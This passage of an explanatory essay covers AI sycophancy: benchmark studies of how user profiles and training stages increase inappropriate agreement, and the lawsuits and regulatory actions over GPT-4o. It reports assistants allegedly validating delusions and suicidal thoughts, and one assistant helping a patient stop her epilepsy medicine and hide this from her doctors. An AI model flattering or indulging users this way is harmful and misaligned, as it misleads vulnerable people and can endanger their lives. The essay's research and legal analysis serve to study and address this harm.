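Even after training is finished, an assistant can become more agreeable when it is given information about who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test, SycoDrift, to measure this. It contains 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, each message designed to elicit agreement. The messages vary in subject, kind of pressure, stakes and how open the person seems to correction. The researchers labelled the validity of each claim in advance and gave every model the same messages, so any difference between conditions comes from what the model was given beforehand.

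They tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A profile of the person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
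| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and coding | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile had little effect, so extra text can't explain the increase. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to correction and 14% of messages from people who welcomed it. Someone like Ruth, who has started avoiding her brother's questions, would probably get less correction than someone who wanted it.

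These figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get bad answers. The effects are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the invented people express their preferences more clearly than most real people do, and the researchers wrote the messages to suit the invented people.

#### Advisers and debating partners

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personal information doesn't always make a model more agreeable. They gave nine models invented descriptions of users, covering traits such as age, job and personality, and had another model compare the replies with ones written without a description. If a description made no difference, the personalised reply would be rated higher on any given quality in 50% of comparisons.

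When people asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but it accepted the user's framing more readily in only 27%. The models used personal information to suggest a different view of the problem. On forum posts about who was in the wrong, this information made the replies more validating but didn't consistently change who got the blame. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

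Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a peer. But they used different questions for each role, so the difference could come from the subject matter. A clearer test would put the same question to a model in both roles. Ruth's assistant arguably changed roles during the month, from advising her about her job to keeping her company in the evenings. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that the same information about her could have helped at first and done harm later.

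In another test, one model defended a position through ten rounds of objections. Having information about the user's traits did not make it give way significantly more often, but it gave way more often when the user's arguments drew on invented personal experience. It also gave way more often when the user kept arguing for a short-term preference that conflicted with their long-term goal.

The result on advice seems to contradict SycoDrift, where profiles increased agreement, but the two studies used different kinds of profiles. Kelley and Riedl removed personal details from questions and assigned traits to them at random, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched each message to its profile. A model may agree more when a profile reveals what the user hopes to hear, but may find something useful to say when the profile only describes her character.

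### Where the two largest investigations conflict

*Don't Blame The Preferences* and the Meta paper agree that people's choices favour agreement only modestly, and both reject the simple explanation that users taught models to flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traces the problem mainly to example answers, and the Meta paper to AI judges and user profiles. These explanations could both be right, because the Meta paper did not test example answers and *Don't Blame The Preferences* did not test profiles or written judging criteria.

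Their definitions of sycophancy differ too. The opinion test counts siding with the user as sycophancy even if her opinion is reasonable, and *ELEPHANT* also counts sympathy for her feelings. Some of the large increase after training on example answers may therefore be ordinary politeness, which the Meta scheme would not count against a model. The intermediate versions of OLMo 3 are public, so anyone could run SycoDrift on them to measure how much of the increase is inappropriate.

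Model size may also matter. The models in the three families have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Meta experiment on AI judges used a model at the bottom of that range. Only the results on profiles cover the kind of assistant Ruth would use.

### What developers could change and outsiders could check

| Stage | What a developer could change | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
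| Example answers | Rewrite or remove answers that agree without grounds | The data, or the model before and after training on it |
| Preference data | Use raters who didn't write the message, and balance valid and invalid claims | A sample of the data and the instructions to raters |
| Reward model or AI judge | Remove criteria that reward deference | The criteria, or access to score matched replies |
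| Optimisation | Penalise agreement with false claims | The model before and after optimisation |
| Personalisation | Withhold the profile when a question calls for correction | An ordinary account with memory switched on and off |

An outside reviewer could easily verify only the last of these changes. Verifying the others would require the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreeing replies score one point higher, the developer subtracts one point from any reply that agrees with Ruth's false claim. The rate of agreement then stays at 40%, its level before optimisation. The penalty doesn't remove the tendency to agree that the model learned from the example answers. It also requires software that reliably recognises agreement, which is hard when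 a reply agrees by leaving things out.

An experiment to separate the explanations would train the same open model four times. Two versions would learn from the usual example answers and two from corrected ones. Within each pair, one version would then train on ordinary preference data and the other on data balanced between valid and invalid claims. The corrected answers would have to come from people or from a model that had never had preference training, to avoid copying the habit of agreeing from another model. The researchers would run SycoDrift after every stage, with and without profiles. They could also repeat the preference training with ratings from the people who wrote the messages, to test whether those people reward agreement more than independent raters do.

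If the corrected examples kept inappropriate agreement low whichever preferences the model was trained on next, the developer's choice of examples would be the main cause of the tendency. If inappropriate agreement came back after training on ordinary preferences, people's choices would be enough to teach it. The formula predicts that it would hardly come back in a model that started with a rate of 1%, unless people reward flattery much more strongly than the existing data suggest.

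## Who answers when the judgment is wrong

An experiment like that could show which stage of training made an assistant flatter people, but not who should pay if the flattery costs Ruth her savings. Responsibility for an assistant includes at least four duties: writing the standard for acceptable influence, measuring the assistant against it, approving its release, and compensating the people it harms.

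| Duty | Who holds it now | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The developer, within the EU's rules on manipulation and, from July 2027, California's rules for children | Legislatures |
| Measuring against it | The developer, plus outside testers where they have access and, by 2029, auditors of children's companion chatbots | For adults, usually nobody |
| Approving release | The developer | A court or regulator, usually after the release |
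| Compensating those harmed | Nobody, until a developer settles or loses in court | Judges, juries and appeal courts |

OpenAI performed the first three duties itself when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Separating these duties makes it easier to say who was at fault. If an auditor correctly reports that an assistant follows a bad rule, the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule. If a manager releases an assistant despite a bad test result, the tester has done nothing wrong.

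### Two kinds of error

A developer can serve a distorted preference, as Ruth's assistant may have done by indulging her taste for agreement. It can also override a healthy one, as OpenAI may have done to the writer who had built a working routine around GPT-4o.

When an assistant serves a distorted preference, the user can complain, but she may be too fond of the assistant to do so, or she may have died. Her family can sue over a death, and sometimes a third party can sue too. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over its treatment of her former boyfriend. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces part of her complaint in *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). She alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions and told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". OpenAI's automated system closed his account in August 2025, but the next day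 an employee decided this had been a "mistake" and restored it. Doe says he used ChatGPT to harass her, and that OpenAI promised to act on her report but did nothing.

If Doe's account is accurate, the employee restored a dangerous customer's access to his assistant while trying not to shut out a legitimate customer. Doe had no say in that decision and could challenge it only afterwards.

People have a much weaker legal case when a developer overrides their healthy preferences. If an assistant refuses Ruth an hour of sympathy, she has lost something, but few lawyers would take a case worth so little. Companies' terms of service usually let them change or withdraw features. According to the Assembly committee, California's SB 243 allows only someone who has suffered "injury in fact" from a violation of that law to sue under it. The law doesn't require companies to provide the assistant people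 want. Overriding a preference also leaves less evidence, because the user may simply stop using the product, whereas a harmful conversation leaves a transcript.

This imbalance gives companies a reason to interfere too much once they fear lawsuits. Let p be the probability that a user's preference is distorted, H the harm from serving it if it is, and L the loss from overriding it if it is healthy. Overriding does more good than harm when:

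p > L / (H + L)

If H is 900 and L is 100, the company should step in when p is above 10%. Suppose it bears only 10 of L, through customers who leave, but expects courts to make it pay all of H. It would then serve its own interest by stepping in when p is above 10 / 910, or about 1%. If it faced no threat of lawsuits and bore only 2 of H, it would step in only when p is above 10 / 12, or about 83%.

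### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

By 10 October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Trends summarises. Adam Raine's parents filed the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's most destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

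In early 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI under one judge and paused them until they had a trial judge. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful death suits. But of the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their request, only five included wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two of the eight, including *Raine*, concerned minors. In the *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Murphy declined to add another case for now and left that decision to the trial judge.

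On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the Raines' claims.

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, after the Journal's count. They allege that in January GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine, encouraged her to hide it from her doctors and explained away her symptoms. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that she was about to lose her job at Amazon and feared that the drug's effect on her speech would hurt her in interviews. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had expressed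 concern about the plan at least 158 times. She evidently wanted to stop the drug but kept doubting that she should. An assistant that supported only her wish to stop was therefore ignoring much of what she told it.

Her parents also use OpenAI's own rules against it. The Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents argue that if OpenAI could set a hard limit for copyright, it could have set one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the model is no longer available. It had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit.

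If Wan's parents are right about which model she used, she was relying on one that OpenAI had restored after the August 2025 protests.

Some plaintiffs survived, including Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking medical care before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, as Business Standard reports. In November 2026, parents also sued Google on behalf of their 13-year-old daughter, alleging that she became dependent on its Gemini chatbot and exchanged thousands of messages a month with it. Their claims include one under SB 243, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

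### How sycophancy becomes a legal claim

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

| Theory | What a plaintiff argues | How sycophancy could figure in it |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unsafe as designed | The company trained the assistant to please people |
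| Failure to warn | Users did not learn of a risk that the company knew about or should have known about | Nobody told users that the assistant would tend to support their plans |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | It released the assistant without testing it for sycophancy |

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes "sycophantic design" as a criticism of how the system works, separate from complaints about false facts or bad business advice. Plaintiffs can also point to OpenAI's claim, reported by Digital Trends, that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, which suggests that a safer design was possible. This argument looks strongest for Wan, because GPT-5 had been available for about five months when she allegedly began planning to stop her medicine.

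OpenAI argues that product liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. It repeated this argument in November 2026 when it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Canada. The plaintiffs say the company should have alerted the police to the killer's conversations. OpenAI also argued that it had no such duty and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

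An earlier case left these questions unsettled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, and Google after her son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. National Law Review says that she treated the chatbot as a product for the design claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that she left this open. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court decided whether the design had caused the death.

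A social media case gives plaintiffs some encouragement. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a child regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to sycophancy, because an endless feed can keep someone watching whatever videos are in it, but an assistant's flattery consists of the words it writes. Plaintiffs will probably have to find the defect in the company's training choices, such as rewarding thumbs-up ratings.

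### Why causation is hard to prove

Even if GPT-4o's design was defective, Wan's parents must show that the defect caused her death. They have fairly good evidence that she had reduced her medicine, because a test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works. OpenAI could answer that people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine, and that Wan had her own reason to stop taking hers. The parents would then need to show what she would have done with a franker assistant, which nobody can observe.

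Whether a chatbot's conversations with one user caused harm can also be a separate question for each victim. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate and his mother's sued OpenAI in different courts, and the company asked a federal judge to dismiss his estate's case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's.

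Experiments on sycophancy can't fill this gap by themselves. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. If a harm affects a share r₀ of people without the assistant and a larger share r₁ with it, the proportion of harmed users who owe their harm to the assistant is roughly:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If the assistant raises the rate of harm from 2% to 3%, only a third of the harmed users were harmed because of it. None of them could show from these figures alone that the assistant probably caused her harm, because the rate would have to more than double for that. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from her own conversations, such as messages showing that she dropped a plan when a friend objected and took it up again when the assistant praised it.

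Other claims fail before a court considers causation. According to a Mondaq article on defending such claims, a federal court in December 2025 dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had caused a gambling addiction. The court held that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, Ruth could not bring a product liability claim for her lost savings even if she could prove exactly how she lost them.

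### The attorneys general's letter

Public officials can act without waiting for a victim to sue. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and several makers of companion chatbots. The attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy. They were concerned that the companies were breaking laws on defective products, warnings, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

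They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. Several would divide duties that developers now combine. Companies would separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, accept outside audits, and let independent researchers test models before release and publish the results without needing permission. They would also train the people whose ratings shape their models, keep a warning on the screen at all times, recall products they couldn't fix, and tell users who might have received harmful replies.

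Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo points out. But they make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a risk. The attorneys general asked for replies by email, and no company appears to have published one. Google and Character Technologies had not answered a request for comment when California Insider published its report.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it separately on 14 October. Florida and at least four of the other eight states had signed the letter. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the October suits rest mainly on the claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. The suits also cover children's data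 and agents that act against users' wishes, so sycophancy is only part of them.

In their December 2025 letter, the officials described sycophancy as an unintended result of giving users' feedback too much influence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states now cite it as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and build dependency. The states would probably need internal documents to prove that purpose, but they may not have to prove it, because their main claim concerns what OpenAI told the public. That claim also avoids some of the difficulty the families face, since a state can usually challenge misleading marketing without showing that a particular conversation caused a person's death.

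### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry on 11 September 2025 into how companion chatbots affect children. The inquiry also covered what Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI were doing to limit the harm. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

The FTC's records could still matter in court. In January 2026, six days after Judge Conway's settlement order, a lawyer from the firm that represented Garcia asked the agency for its internal assessments of the risks to children. Law Street Media suggests that such documents could help future plaintiffs show that companies should have foreseen the harm.

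FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript*. On 30 September, the FTC nevertheless confirmed a broader investigation into the risks AI companies pose to consumers, but it has not said whether it has found any violations, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This investigation is not specifically about companion chatbots.

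### One release and three ways to assign responsibility

Suppose a developer releases a companion assistant to a million adults. An outside auditor, testing only single conversations, has certified that it sticks to correct answers and doesn't overpraise people. Six months later, 7% of users want to cut down and can't, compared with 4% in a control group that kept the old version. By this test, which relies on users' own meta-preferences, the release has made 30,000 people dependent. If the harm averages $400 per person, the total is $12 million.

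The developer could have spent $500,000 on a month-long trial that would probably have revealed the problem. The release has brought in $40 million in profit, but $30 million of that went to a separate business that sells the assistant as a wellness app. The auditor earned a $200,000 fee.

| Who is responsible | Who pays the $12 million | Likely effect on the next release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
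| Whoever could most cheaply have prevented the harm | The developer | It runs the $500,000 trial | A court must work out afterwards who could have done what |
| Whoever profited | The wellness business pays $9 million, the developer $3 million | Both become wary of heavy use | The business had no control over training |
| Whoever certified the system | The auditor | It tests for dependence or refuses to certify | It can't afford to pay |

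The best general rule seems to be to hold responsible the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because this gives the company that can act a reason to do so. It also lets the responsible party vary with the facts. If the wellness business had switched off a reminder to take breaks, and that had caused the dependence, the business would pay. Profit is a poorer guide to responsibility, because people also pay for assistants that help them. It might still be a sensible basis for funding compensation when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

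An auditor should answer for its own mistakes, such as certifying something it never tested. But a certificate shouldn't excuse the developer, or developers could escape liability by hiring auditors that can't afford to compensate anyone.

None of these rules works if each user has to prove her own case. The release caused 43% of the cases of dependence, so no user could show from the statistics that it probably caused hers. The developer might then pay nothing for $12 million of harm. A regulator could use the control group to estimate the total harm and recover that amount from the developer without identifying the 30,000 people harmed.

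The three rules also fail to make anyone pay for overriding healthy preferences. To avoid another penalty, the developer might limit everyone to 30 minutes a day. If the 930,000 users who were not dependent each lost something worth $20 to them, they would lose $18.6 million in total, more than the harm the limit was meant to prevent. A regulator that fines a company for dependence should therefore also ask what its remedy takes away from other users.

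### The records an inquiry would need

Accountability depends on finding out later what the company knew and why it went ahead with the release. The attorneys general asked companies to name the executives responsible for sycophantic outputs, log incidents publicly, document changes to training, and publish statistics on complaints, but an inquiry into a particular release would need more than that.

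| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The standard in force on the day, including internal instructions | Which rule the company was applying |
| Changes to the training data and the weight of each reward signal | Whether its own choices produced the behaviour |
| Every test result, and any test that staff proposed but did not run | What it knew or could have found out |
| The name of whoever approved the release, with reasons and objections | Who decided, and what they had heard |
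| The revenue and usage forecasts that person saw | Whether money influenced the decision |
| The auditor's instructions, access and exclusions | What the certificate covered |
| Complaints about harm and about unwanted interference, with the responses | Whether the company noticed either kind of error |
| A working copy of the model and its system prompt | Whether others can reproduce the behaviour |

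Companies may neglect a model's working copy once they retire it. If OpenAI's only answer to Wan's parents were that GPT-4o is no longer available, experts on both sides would have to argue from transcripts. With a preserved copy, they could give the model the same history many times and count how often it supported her plan.

Conversations are the most valuable records and the most private. In the Canadian case, OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's whole account history sealed, saying disclosure could affect a police investigation. The government of British Columbia and the school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive material, according to Infobae. A company could protect Ruth's conversations by keeping them encrypted for a fixed period and releasing them only to her, to someone acting for her estate, or under a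 court order.
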